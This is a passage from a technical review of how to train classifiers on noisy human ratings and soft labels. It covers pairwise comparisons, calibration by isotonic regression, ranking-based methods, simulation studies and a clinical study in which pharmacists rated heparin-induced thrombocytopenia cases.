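| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
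| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

The last two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Elicited comparisons did better in six of the seven tasks, but often only slightly. If all pairs in a task were equally far apart, the results for piano notes would imply a σ of about 0.93σ_c, low enough for comparisons to do better. The results for ages would imply about 1.20σ_c, which is too high for that.

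The figure for distances is also uncertain. The 2014 version of the work gave 46% for derived comparisons instead of 20%. In both versions, scores estimated from five workers' numbers put the distances in nearly random order, which fits 46% better.

Workers finished the comparison version sooner in every task, taking 44% to 73% as long. But it presented the same questions in pairs, so it may have required only about half as many answers.

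Shah and colleagues recommend testing both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. Anyone who chooses comparisons should also spread them widely across the items. Their theory shows that if people compare each item only with its neighbours in a list, errors build up and grow much faster with the length of the list than if people compare all pairs.

The workers did not report confidence or probability in any of the tasks, and most were not experts in what they judged. The results support asking for comparisons in some perceptual tasks, but they do not show how noisy comparisons by a hospital's clinicians will be.

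### When every rater uses a different scale

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that a rater's scores can contain useful information beyond the rater's ranking, even if raters' scales differ in unknown ways and an adversary chooses them. This contradicts what many researchers believe. The proof assumes only that each rater gives higher numbers to better items.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one. Neither reviewer ranks the papers, so without the scores one can only guess which is better. Choosing the paper with the higher score can do no better than guessing. If the second reviewer's scores are always above the first's, this rule picks whichever paper the second reviewer received, and is right half the time. They showed that no deterministic rule can beat guessing for every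 possible pair of reviewers' scales.

A randomized rule can, by choosing the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap between the scores. One version uses the probability (1 + w)/2, where w is gap/(1 + gap).

Suppose the papers' true values are 0.3 and 0.7, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score. If that reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.3 and 1.7, and the rule chooses correctly 79% of the time. If the reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.7 and 1.3, and the rule chooses correctly 31% of the time. The average is 55%, which is better than guessing because the true difference of 0.4 widens the gap between the scores to 1.4 in the first case and narrows it to 0.6 in the second.

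The gain is small. In simulations with one biased reviewer, the best setting made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. But with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, the same setting made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would have made none.

Wang and Shah also warn that workers who spend little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own rankings. Their theorems concern finding the right order, not training a model to predict probabilities. The theorems show that scores from mismatched raters contain some extra information, but if every annotator can rate several of the same cases, an engineer will usually learn more by estimating how each annotator uses the scale.

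### Training a classifier on pairs

A ranking model gives scores without a cut-off between the classes. In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021) developed Pcomp classification, which trains a classifier using only pairs in which one example is known to be more likely to be positive than the other.

Their method assumes that the person supplying the pairs knows both class labels, and accepts any ordered pair except one that puts a negative example above a positive one. If half of all patients are ill, this rule makes two-thirds of the patients in the "more likely" position ill and one-third of the others. The engineer can then label the first group positive and the second negative, and adjust the loss for the known share of wrong labels. The adjusted loss is

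average over the first group of [ℓ₊ − πℓ₋] + average over the second group of [ℓ₋ − (1 − π)ℓ₊]

where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the losses for calling a patient positive or negative, and π is the share of all patients who are ill. On average it equals the ordinary classification loss, and the error from having limited data shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. The comparisons do not reveal π, so it has to come from elsewhere.

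The assumption about how pairs arise does not describe clinicians well, because they compare probabilities without knowing the outcomes. Suppose half of the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, and the clinician orders every unequal pair correctly. Only 55% of the patients in the "more likely" position would then be ill, not the two-thirds that the assumption implies. With cross-entropy, the adjusted loss would keep falling as the model's predictions for the two groups moved past 40% and 60% towards 0% and 100%. In this example, the model would still rank the two groups correctly and place each on the correct side of 50%, but its probabilities would be wrong.

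*Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* describes ConfDiff, a method that uses the size of the gap between two patients' probabilities as well as its direction. For each pair, someone states c, the second patient's probability minus the first's. The loss for the first patient uses π − c in place of the soft label, where π is the base rate. Averaged over all possible second patients, π − c equals the first patient's probability. ConfDiff is therefore another form of soft-label training, with π supplying the overall level of probability that differences alone leave out.

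Taking the difference between two of a clinician's ratings also cancels a constant bias, such as rating everyone 0.1 too high, but it doesn't correct for a clinician who stretches the scale. The difference is also noisier than a single rating. If two independent ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.15, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.21.

A theorem in the paper bounds the harm from inaccurate inputs. The bound grows with the average absolute error in the differences, c, and with the error in the base rate, π. It overstates the harm from random noise, because c enters the loss only as a multiplier, as a rating does in cross-entropy, so errors that average zero cancel over many pairs. Bias in the differences and error in the base rate do not cancel.

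The researchers tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which they divided into two equally common classes. The best version of ConfDiff classified 84.3% of images correctly, compared with 77.9% for the best version of Pcomp and 87.1% for training on ordinary class labels. The researchers generated the confidence differences with a model trained on class labels, so the test shows how useful accurate differences are, but not whether people can supply them.

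### Turning a ranking into probabilities

Outcome labels can turn a ranking into probabilities. Menon and colleagues prove that if a model ranks patients as well as possible and its scores are calibrated, the scores equal the real probabilities. The best possible ranking score always increases with the real probability, so all patients with the same score have the same risk. If the scores are also calibrated, 30% of the patients who score 0.30 turn out to be ill, so every patient with that score must have had a 30% risk.

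Both conditions are necessary. Calibrated scores can still fail to tell patients apart. And no curve that maps scores to probabilities can undo a bias that changed how patients are ranked, such as overrating everyone who has just had surgery.

Menon and colleagues propose training with a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression, which finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes while never decreasing as the score rises. Suppose six patients, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth outcomes are out of order, so the method averages them and assigns probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

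In the example, the highest-scoring patient was ill, so the method would give any future patient with a higher score a probability of 100%. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, is safer when there are few outcomes. The two parameters set the shift and scale that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models leave undetermined.

*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025), which considers adding experts' confidence scores to hard labels, notes that there is still little theory on how the quality of soft labels affects a model's performance on new data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) provides some theory for a narrower problem. It aims to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a dataset, using soft labels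 that may be wrong, such as a doctor's subjective confidence.

If the soft labels are distorted but in the right order, isotonic regression with one outcome label per example gives an estimate that becomes exact as the data grow. However, the main term of the error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving that term takes eight times as many examples.

Random noise adds a term to the guarantee that is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, and more examples do not remove it. This fits the earlier finding that recalibrating noisy ratings can make them worse training targets. Reducing the noise requires more ratings or votes for each example. If the soft label is the share of m people who vote yes, the standard deviation is at most 1/(2√m), or 0.1 for 25 voters.

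The choice of curve also matters. Ushio and colleagues compared ten calibration methods on six real datasets. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling were among the best on most of the datasets. Sorting the labels into bins worked well only with a suitable number of bins. A more flexible three-parameter curve did much worse on several datasets.

One of their datasets shows why the labels used for calibration must be outcomes rather than judgments. It contains 32,829 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' average score as the soft label and acceptance or rejection as the class label. Acceptance is also a judgment, so calibrating on it shows how likely the committee was to accept a paper with a given score, not how likely the paper was to be good. A hospital that calibrated its clinicians' ratings on their own diagnoses would have the same problem.

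## Simulations: how training methods respond as noise is added to the ratings

The calculations so far mostly concern averages over similar patients. An engineer usually has a few hundred examples, each with many measurements, and has to choose a training method. Researchers test such methods by simulation. They start with data with known true values, add a chosen amount of noise to create artificial ratings, train several models, and check each model against the true values. The results depend heavily on the kind of noise and on whether it also affects the class labels.

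### Four methods

Between 2011 and 2014, Nguyen developed four methods with Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht, each meant to fix a weakness in the previous one. All four use a linear model, which scores patient i as w·xᵢ, where xᵢ lists the patient's measurements and w lists the weight of each measurement.

The simplest method is regression on the ratings. It chooses the weights that minimise

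(1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − rᵢ)² + Q(w)

where rᵢ is the rating, N is the number of patients and Q(w) is a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from fitting quirks of a small sample. The class labels serve only to choose a cut-off between "at risk" and "not at risk" afterwards, and AUC ignores that cut-off. A variant that fits the log-odds of the ratings had almost the same AUC on every data set when the ratings were free of noise.

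The pairwise method replaces the squared error with two other penalties, one for class errors and one for misordered pairs. It minimises

Q(w) + B Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + C Σ max(0, 1 − (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ))

Here yᵢ is 1 for "at risk" and −1 for "not at risk", and b shifts the cut-off between the classes. The first sum covers every patient and is the usual penalty of a support vector machine. The second covers every pair in which patient i has a higher rating than patient j. If b is 0 and the model scores the clinician's two at-risk patients 0.4 and 0.9, the class penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with the higher rating scores only 0.5 higher than the other, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.5.

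The constants B and C set the weight of each sum. With C at 0, the method is an ordinary support vector machine that ignores the ratings. Nguyen chose both constants by cross-validation, training the model on two-thirds of the available examples, checking it on the remaining third, and repeating this with each third in turn.

This method should tolerate noise because small errors in ratings usually move a patient by only a few ranks and so change few pairs. If a model gives its lowest score to the patient with the second-lowest of 100 ratings, it gets only one pair wrong, whereas giving that score to the patient with the highest rating gets 99 pairs wrong. The method tolerates noise less well when ratings bunch together. If half of the 100 ratings lie between 0.10 and 0.12, an error of 0.02 can move a patient past dozens of others.

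The other two methods reduce the number of pairs. One sorts the examples by rating into five bins of equal size and penalises misordered pairs only if the two examples come from different bins. The other compares each example with the four boundaries between the bins, and training sets the positions of the boundaries along with the weights. If a boundary lies at a score of 2, examples from the bins above it should score at least 3, and examples from the bins below it at most 1. The pair penalty becomes

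C Σ max(0, 1 − zᵢⱼ(w·xᵢ − bⱼ))

where bⱼ is the position of boundary j, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if example i belongs above that boundary and −1 if it belongs below.

| Method | Order constraints with 100 examples | With 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Pairs from different bins | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Examples against four boundaries | 400 | 4,000 |

Dropping pairs within bins removes only about a fifth of the constraints, and their number still grows with the square of the number of examples. If each example is instead compared with the bin boundaries, the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of examples. In Nguyen's tests, the boundary method had about the same AUC as the two methods that use pairs, and its training time grew much more slowly.

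### Tests on five public data sets

None of the data sets in the public UCI collection had both class labels and ratings, so Nguyen derived both from five data sets in which each example has a measured number, such as the strength of a concrete sample. He rescaled this number to run from 0 to 1 and used it as the rating. He labeled the quarter of examples with the highest values as the positive class. He trained the models on sets of 20 to 160 examples and averaged the results over 100 random draws.

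Without noise, every method that used the ratings had a higher AUC than logistic regression or a support vector machine trained on class labels alone. Regression on the ratings did best on two of the five data sets, the pairwise method on two, and the boundary method on one.

Nguyen then added noise in proportion to each rating:

noisy rating = rating × (1 + k × Z)

Z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant k is 0.05 for weak noise, 0.15 for moderate and 0.30 for strong. Noisy ratings below 0 became 0 and those above 1 became 1.

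On the concrete data, regression clearly beat the models trained on class labels under weak noise. Its lead shrank under moderate noise, and it did worse than they did under strong noise. The pairwise method and its two variants that need less computation beat both regression and the class-label models at all three noise levels. Results on the other data sets were similar. The ranking methods beat the class-label models at every noise level, whereas regression sometimes did worse than logistic regression.

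In a separate test with weak noise, ratings helped more when positive examples were rarer, possibly because class labels then put fewer pairs of examples in order. Class labels order only pairs with one positive and one negative example, so among 100 examples they order 900 pairs if 10 are positive and 2,500 if 50 are. Ratings order all 4,950 pairs in both cases.

These tests are the most direct evidence for Heim and Hauskrecht's advice to train on order, but they do not isolate the effect of order. Noise was added only to the ratings, so the class labels stayed accurate. The pairwise method trained on both. If the ratings were too noisy to help, cross-validation could reduce C and leave something close to an ordinary support vector machine trained on the clean labels. Regression trained only on the ratings. A fairer comparison would be with a method that keeps the class penalty but replaces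 the pair penalty with C Σ (w·xᵢ − rᵢ)². This method would use the same information as the pairwise method but fit the ratings' values rather than their order. Nguyen did not include such a method.

The form of the noise also favoured ranking. Because the noise is proportional to the true value, low ratings are nearly exact. Under strong noise, examples with true values of 0.10 and 0.20 come out in the wrong order about 7% of the time. This would rise to about 31% if every rating had a standard deviation of 0.14, roughly the figure Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. Negative examples have the lowest values, and with 75 of them out of 100, more than half of all pairs consist of two negatives. At the top of the scale, the noise is large, and the limit at 1 pulls the average rating down. Under strong noise, an example with a true value of 0.90 gets an average rating of about 0.83.

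By Juslin and colleagues' estimate, human noise is closest to the strong level, out of the three simulated, for much of the rating scale. Strong noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 at a rating of 0.47, whereas moderate noise reaches 0.14 only at a rating of 0.93 and weak noise never exceeds 0.05. At the strong level, regression on the concrete data did worse than training on clean class labels.

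This is consistent with the earlier result that random noise leaves the best prediction unchanged, because that result applies to a model trained on unlimited data. The five data sets have between 8 and 48 measurements per example. With 160 examples and 48 weights to estimate, a model has only about three examples per weight, so much of the noise remains in its estimates.

### Binning to remove unreliable pairs

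The pairwise method treats a pair rated 0.70 and 0.71 the same as a pair rated 0.10 and 0.90. Xue and Hauskrecht object in *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels* (2016) that this gives full weight to the orderings that noise is most likely to have reversed. They group the ratings into bins and drop pairs that fall in the same bin. Nguyen had used binning to save computation. If ratings are spread evenly over the scale and divided into five equal bins, two ratings in the same bin differ by about 0.07 on average. Some close pairs remain, such as 0.79 and 0.81, which fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.80.

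The number of bins determines how much of the ratings' order the method keeps. With as many bins as examples, it keeps the full ranking. With two bins, it only separates high ratings from low ones, much as a class label does. Xue and Hauskrecht suggest using the cube root of the number of examples, rounded down, which gives 4 bins for 100 examples and 10 for 1,000. They took this rule from research on histograms, so it does not depend on how noisy the ratings are. An engineer who expects very noisy ratings might reasonably use fewer bins.

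They tested the rule on the housing data, one of the five sets in the earlier experiments, at noise levels of 10% and 30%. A model that fitted the ratings directly lost much of its accuracy at both levels. The methods based on order lost less, and the binned boundary method was the most consistent. It also tended to beat a pairwise model trained on randomly selected pairs with the same number of constraints, so the number of constraints cannot explain that advantage. De Vries and Thierens report that *Efficient Learning of Classification Models from Soft-label Information by Binning and Ranking* (2017) also found that binning reduces the harm from Gaussian noise.

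The comparison on the housing data has the same weakness as Nguyen's, because the binned method also trained on clean class labels. The model that fitted the ratings was based on logistic regression. If it used squared error on the log-odds, as Nguyen's variant did, small errors in ratings near 0 and 1 would have had a large influence on the fit, putting the model at a further disadvantage.

Asking for categories from the start also works when the answers are accurate. In *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback* (2017), Xue and Hauskrecht replaced the numbers with ordered categories, such as "weakly agree" and "agree", on six public data sets. For three of the sets, they made the categories by dividing the range of a measured number into seven equal parts. Models trained on both the categories and class labels beat models trained on class labels alone. This shows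 that a coarse scale can carry useful information, but because the experiment added no noise, it doesn't show whether people would use a coarse scale more reliably than a fine one.

Both teams also tried active learning, in which the model selects the examples that a person should label next. Nguyen selected examples from regions where the model's predictions differed most from the ratings. This worked no better than choosing at random, and adding ratings helped more than active learning at all three noise levels. Xue and Hauskrecht selected the example whose label was likely to change the model's other predictions the most, and this worked better than choosing at random. If an engineer can do only one, Nguyen's results favour collecting ratings over active learning.

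### When clean class labels overtake noisy soft labels

De Vries and Thierens began with a simpler simulation. They drew points from two overlapping classes centred at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The task was to estimate the centre of the first class from between 4 and 10,000 points.

With class labels, the estimate is the average position of the points in the first class. With soft labels, it is the average position of all the points, weighted by each point's probability of belonging to the first class. The researchers could calculate these probabilities because they knew both clouds exactly. If the classes are equally common, a point at the first class's centre, (0.5, 0.5), has a 73% chance of belonging to that class. If only 1% of points belong to the first class, the chance is 2.7%.

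Exact soft labels gave better estimates than class labels at every sample size. Their advantage was largest in small samples, and it was larger when the first class was rare. De Vries and Thierens then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels, cut off any values below 0 or above 1, and left the class labels clean. Noisy soft labels were still better in small samples, but class labels overtook them as the samples grew. In large samples, the advantage of class labels increased as the first class became rarer.

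The cut-off explains much of this result because it stops the noise from averaging out. A point whose true probability is 1% cannot receive a weight below 0, so the noise raises its average weight to more than 4%. When the first class makes up 1% of the data, most of the total weight then comes from points in the other class, and the estimated centre ends up closer to the wrong cloud. Adding points would bring the estimate towards the right centre if the noise averaged out, but it cannot correct the error caused by the cut-off.

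People who rate rare events face the same limit, so engineers who use their ratings as weights should check whether the average rating is close to the known rate of the illness.

### Seventeen data sets and six kinds of noise

For their main experiments, de Vries and Thierens needed realistic data with known probabilities. They trained a model on a real data set and treated its predictions as the true classes. They then hid some of the measurements, filled in 1,000 plausible values for them, and recorded how often the model predicted each class. For example, if they hid a patient's blood sugar level and the model predicted diabetes for 650 of the 1,000 values, the patient's soft label would be [0.65, 0.35]. Hiding more measurements made the labels less certain, so they created a low-uncertainty and a high-uncertainty version of each data set.

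They used 17 data sets with between 690 and 12,958 examples and between 2 and 11 classes. All were tables of measurements, and the journal version by de Vries and Thierens focuses only on such data. They combined each way of using the labels with four standard classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and decision trees. Class-label methods trained on the most probable class. Soft-label methods used the whole soft label, for instance by entering each example once per class, weighted by that class's probability. Some methods of each type trained a single model, and others trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

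Without noise, the best soft-label ensemble had a significantly higher AUC than the best class-label ensemble with three of the four classifiers. With naive Bayes, the difference was not significant. Results varied more for single models. Entering each example once per class beat the class-label methods with logistic regression and decision trees, but did worse than they did with the support vector machine. De Vries and Thierens also tried discarding the least certain examples before training on class labels. On average, this never beat an ordinary class-label ensemble trained on all the examples, so it is usually better to keep the uncertain ones.

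Four of the six kinds of noise were the shapes of miscalibration described earlier. The formula for a probability p is

distorted p = p + (β/ε) × sin(επp)

The constant β sets the strength of the distortion and ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. The constant ε is 1 for overprediction and underprediction, and 2 for overextremity and underextremity. With overprediction at full strength, a probability of 0.65 becomes 0.65 + 0.3 × sin(0.65π), or 0.917.

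| Type of miscalibration | β | ε | 0.65 becomes | 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 0.3 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.997 |
| Underprediction | −0.3 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.903 |
| Overextremity | −0.3 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.996 |
| Underextremity | 0.3 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.904 |

The two probabilities stay in order in every row. The formula would reverse some pairs only if β exceeded about 0.32. To make the distortion less regular, de Vries and Thierens multiplied each example's shift by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which can change the order.

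The simulation applies the formula to the probability of the most likely class, so with two classes "overprediction" can lower a patient's stated risk. For example, a patient with a 20% risk has an 80% probability of being healthy. Overprediction raises that 80% to about 98%, which lowers the stated risk to about 2%. The simulation therefore covers clinicians who are too sure or not sure enough of their verdicts, but not clinicians who overstate every patient's risk.

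Soft-label ensembles had the highest AUC under all four types of miscalibration, in both the low-uncertainty and high-uncertainty data. Mild miscalibration sometimes improved the class-label methods, but their AUC was still lower. Soft-label ensembles also had the smallest average gap between predicted and true probabilities in the high-uncertainty data. In the low-uncertainty data, the two types of ensemble had more similar gaps.

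The other two kinds of noise were meant to be random, and they harmed the soft-label methods more than the class-label methods. Soft-label ensembles still had the higher AUC in the high-uncertainty data, but class-label ensembles matched or slightly beat them in the low-uncertainty data with heavy noise.

How the researchers generated this noise helps explain the difference. In the simpler version, part of each class's probability moves to the other classes. With two classes and a strength of 0.3, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.66. A random factor again varies the size of the shift, but the average stays at 0.66. Most of this "random" noise is therefore a systematic pull towards 50%, which collecting more examples does not remove.

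Choosing the most probable class largely corrects the noise's pull toward 0.5 when the true probability is extreme. The noise changes a probability of 0.98 to 0.69 on average, and the class label replaces that with 1, which is closer to the truth. But the noise changes 0.65 to 0.56, and replacing that with 1 makes the error much larger. At this noise level, the most probable class changes for only about 9% of examples, regardless of how certain they were. Class labels therefore work well despite this noise when most examples are clear-cut.

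### Why the two groups seem to disagree

Nguyen, Xue and Hauskrecht found that fitting noisy ratings directly can be worse than ignoring them, while de Vries and Thierens found that methods which use the values of noisy soft labels usually beat class labels. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treated the class labels. Nguyen et al. kept them clean, so under strong noise they were comparing regression on noisy ratings with training on correct labels. In their experiments with 17 data sets, de Vries and Thierens chose the most probable class after adding noise, so noise could make the class label wrong too. In their simulation with two clouds, they kept the class labels clean and also found that class labels could work better.

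Even without added noise, the class labels differed in quality. In Nguyen's data, an example just above the cut-off was always positive, and the test used the same cut-off. In the 17 data sets, hidden measurements affected the true class. If an example had a soft label of [0.65, 0.35], its most probable class was wrong 35% of the time, and only the soft label recorded that uncertainty.

The amount of data and the training methods also differed. Nguyen used at most 160 training examples, while de Vries and Thierens trained on 70% of each data set, or about 480 to 9,070 examples. De Vries and Thierens's best methods were ensembles, which reduce the effect of errors in individual labels by averaging many models, whereas Nguyen's regression was a single linear model.

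Neither group compared training on the ratings' values with training on their order under the same conditions, since De Vries and Thierens did not test a ranking method and Nguyen did not test an ensemble trained on soft labels. The experiments do show that the choice of method depends on where the class labels come from. If the labels come from accurate later tests, an engineer has good reason to give them more weight as the data set grows. If they are only the clinician's ratings rounded to yes or no, they add no information, and rounding helps mainly when most cases are clear-cut.

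### What simulated noise leaves out

In all these simulations, the errors in different ratings are independent. In real ratings, confidence carries over from one case to the next, as the experiments on confidence showed, and a clinician may also become stricter or more lenient during a long session. Correlated errors like these average out more slowly. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the error variance to 1% of its original size if the errors are independent, but only to about 11% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1.

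Shared errors can also make the order of ratings more reliable than the simulations suggest. If the errors in two ratings from the same session each have a standard deviation of 0.15 and their correlation is 0.5, the error in the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.21 if the errors were independent. Pairs from the same session may therefore deserve more weight than pairs from different days.

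The simulations also give every example the same kind of rater. In a hospital, one clinician might rate every patient 0.10 too low and another 0.10 too high. If the first sees a patient with a 70% risk and the second sees one with a 55% risk, their ratings will be 0.60 and 0.65, which puts the patients in the wrong order. An engineer can avoid this by pairing only patients whom the same clinician rated, when training on order, or by adding an adjustable constant for each clinician, when training on values. Both remedies require a record of who gave each rating. De Vries and Thierens left this information out so that their methods would work on any soft-labelled data.

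Some errors depend on the patient's measurements, as in the earlier example of clinicians who overrate everyone who has just had heart surgery. De Vries and Thierens excluded this kind of noise because there are so many ways to model it. But it may be the most harmful kind, since a model whose inputs include the surgery can learn the mistake as if it were a medical fact.

Verdict labels usually contain the rater's errors, but neither set of simulations reproduces how this happens. Nguyen's class labels had no errors, and those of de Vries and Thierens were determined entirely by the noisy soft labels. A real clinician who misreads a record may call a healthy patient "at risk" and add a rating of 0.80, so that both answers contain the same mistake. The rating may also contain noise from choosing a number, which does not affect the verdict. Because the verdicts can contain the clinician's mistakes,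 choosing the constants B and C by cross-validation against verdict labels would favour whichever settings best reproduce the clinician's opinion.

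## Studies with ratings from clinicians and other experts

In the simulations, the researchers chose how noisy the ratings were, but ratings from real experts contain errors of unknown size and distribution. Few studies have trained models on such ratings. Two of the most relevant used the same clinical project on heparin-induced thrombocytopenia.

### Three pharmacists and 377 cases

Heparin prevents blood clots, but in some patients long treatment triggers an immune reaction that can lead to clots and death. Nguyen wanted to train a model to warn doctors about patients at risk, and described the work in the thesis and in a medical journal article, *Learning classification models with soft-label information* (2014).

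The researchers used the electronic records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients and divided each hospital stay into 24-hour steps, producing more than 51,000 cases that each described one patient at one moment. Few cases were positive, so the researchers favoured those more likely to be positive, such as cases where a doctor ordered a confirming blood test within the next day. Three experts in clinical pharmacy independently judged the same 377 cases. For the model, the researchers reduced each case to 50 measurements, including the latest platelet count, its recent trend and the time since the patient first received heparin.

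The experts answered two questions about each case on a single form. In the first, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the evidence indicated that the patient was at risk. In the second, they chose one of four answers to show how far they agreed with an imagined computer alert about the patient. Any agreement, weak or strong, was counted as a "yes", so the class labels in this study are verdict labels.

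| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for "yes" cases | 51 | 59 | 48 |
| Average score for "no" cases | 14 | 28 | 39 |
| Strongly agree | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weakly agree | 85 | 53 | 105 |
| Weakly disagree | 141 | 235 | 181 |
| Strongly disagree | 148 | 89 | 90 |

The third expert's scores hardly distinguish "yes" cases from "no" cases. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, a random "yes" case has a higher score than a random "no" case about 94% of the time for expert 1, 97% for expert 2 and only 68% for expert 3. An engineer can run this check without outcome labels. A poor result does not prove that the scores are mostly noise, because the two questions differ. For example, an expert might think a patient is at risk but reject the alert because the doctors have already stopped the heparin.

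On average, two experts gave the same verdict on 82% of cases. Since most verdicts were "no", they would have agreed on about 66% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

(0.82 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.47

A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the four categories, kappa was 0.34.

The thesis also tabulates how each pair of experts answered the same cases, and these tables show that graded answers carry information that a plain "no" would lose. When one expert strongly disagreed with an alert, another expert agreed with it only 3% of the time, compared with 17% when the first expert disagreed weakly.

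### Fitting the scores and ranking by them

Nguyen trained separate models for each expert on 20 to 250 cases, tested them on cases outside the training data, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. He used sampling weights to correct for the extra positive cases. The table gives AUCs for a support vector machine trained on class labels, regression on the scores, and the pairwise ranking method from the simulations, which uses both the scores and the class labels. The last column shows the same ranking method with the four categories instead of the scores.

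| Expert | Training cases | Class labels only | Regression on scores | Ranking by scores | Ranking by categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.586 | 0.592 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.743 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.783 | 0.701 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.509 | 0.556 | 0.622 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.671 | 0.699 | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.811 | 0.729 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
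| 3 | 20 | 0.612 | 0.507 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.763 | 0.567 | 0.779 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.790 | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.819 |

With 250 cases, regression did worse than class labels for all three experts, by 0.08 for the first two and 0.20 for the third. Nguyen's conclusion that it did worse for all three does not hold for expert 2 with fewer cases. Regression on that expert's scores beat the support vector machine trained on class labels at four of the five training sizes up to 120 cases, then almost stopped improving while the support vector machine overtook it. Biased ratings should produce this pattern, as in the break-even calculation for outcome labels. Here the test labels are the expert's own verdicts, so any consistent difference between scores and verdicts acts as a bias.

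Ranking by scores did better. For expert 1, it had a significantly higher AUC than training on class labels with up to 90 training cases. For expert 2, the best ranking method was significantly better with up to 160 cases. For expert 3, the advantage over the support vector machine was at most about 0.02 and not significant, so the scores added little or nothing to the class labels.

The version of ranking that ignores pairs within the same bin did worse than class labels at every training size for expert 3, and with 90 or more training cases for expert 1. This is surprising, since binning had reduced the harm from noise in simulations. The cause may be the experts' use of round numbers. If 30 patients all have a score of 20, making the bins equal in size can split these patients between two bins, which trains the model on an order that the expert never expressed.

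As in the simulations, the comparison is unfair to regression, which was not trained on the class labels. Here the test also measured how well each model predicted those labels. Nguyen blames regression's poor results on badly calibrated scores and on the overlap between the scores for "yes" and "no" cases. Overlap convincingly explains the result for expert 3 but less so for expert 1, who scored a "yes" case above a "no" case about 94% of the time. Regression trained on expert 1's scores still had an AUC of only 0.70. Regression is also trained to reproduce differences that have little to do with the verdict, such as a score of 5 for one "no" case and 25 for another.

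Expert 3's verdicts were no harder to learn than the others'. With 90 cases and verdicts alone, the AUC was 0.76 for expert 3, 0.74 for expert 1 and 0.67 for expert 2. Nguyen also used the verdicts to estimate how consistently each expert treated similar cases. Expert 3 was the most consistent by this estimate, though he warns that it is hard to interpret by itself. A person can evidently judge cases consistently and still give ratings useless for training. An engineer who finds that an expert's ratings do not help should therefore still keep the expert's verdicts.

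### Four categories against a hundred points

For all three experts, ranking by the four categories worked better than ranking by the scores when training cases were scarce. With 20 cases, the gain in AUC was 0.03 for expert 1, 0.09 for expert 2 and 0.08 for expert 3. With 250 cases, the gain was about 0.02 for expert 2, 0.01 for expert 3 and nothing for expert 1.

Using the categories also reduced the number of labelled cases needed. The ranking model reached an AUC of about 0.79 with 40 of expert 1's cases, 0.80 with 90 of expert 2's and 0.79 with 60 of expert 3's. Models trained on class labels alone needed roughly 200 cases to do as well.

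Nearly all of this gain must come from dividing the "no" cases into weak and strong, because the experts chose "strongly agree" only four times in 1,131 answers. This division lets many more pairs of cases be ordered. Among expert 1's 377 cases, the class labels order 36% of all pairs, and the categories order 66%.

The experiment does not properly test whether people use coarse scales more reliably than fine ones. The comparison favored the categories because the researchers derived the verdicts from them. A "weakly disagree" could therefore never contradict a "no", whereas a score of 60 could. The experts also used the score to rate risk and the categories to judge the alert, but a fair comparison would ask the same question on both scales. Nguyen acknowledges that the two answers may also have influenced each other, because the experts submitted them together on the same form.

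On a labelling form, experts should grade the same judgement that the model will have to predict. If the model must predict whether a pharmacist would accept an alert, pharmacists should rate how firmly they accept or reject it.

The order of the categories also mattered. Nguyen trained another model that treated the categories as unrelated classes, merging the few strong agreements with the weak ones. It had a lower AUC than the ranking model for every expert at every training size. For expert 2, with 120 or more training cases, it also had a lower AUC than the support vector machine trained on class labels. This is partly because such a model has more weights to estimate.

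As in the simulations, ratings helped more than active learning. A ranking model trained on randomly chosen cases with ratings beat class-label models trained on cases chosen by active learning. Combining ratings with active learning improved performance further for expert 1 but not for the other two.

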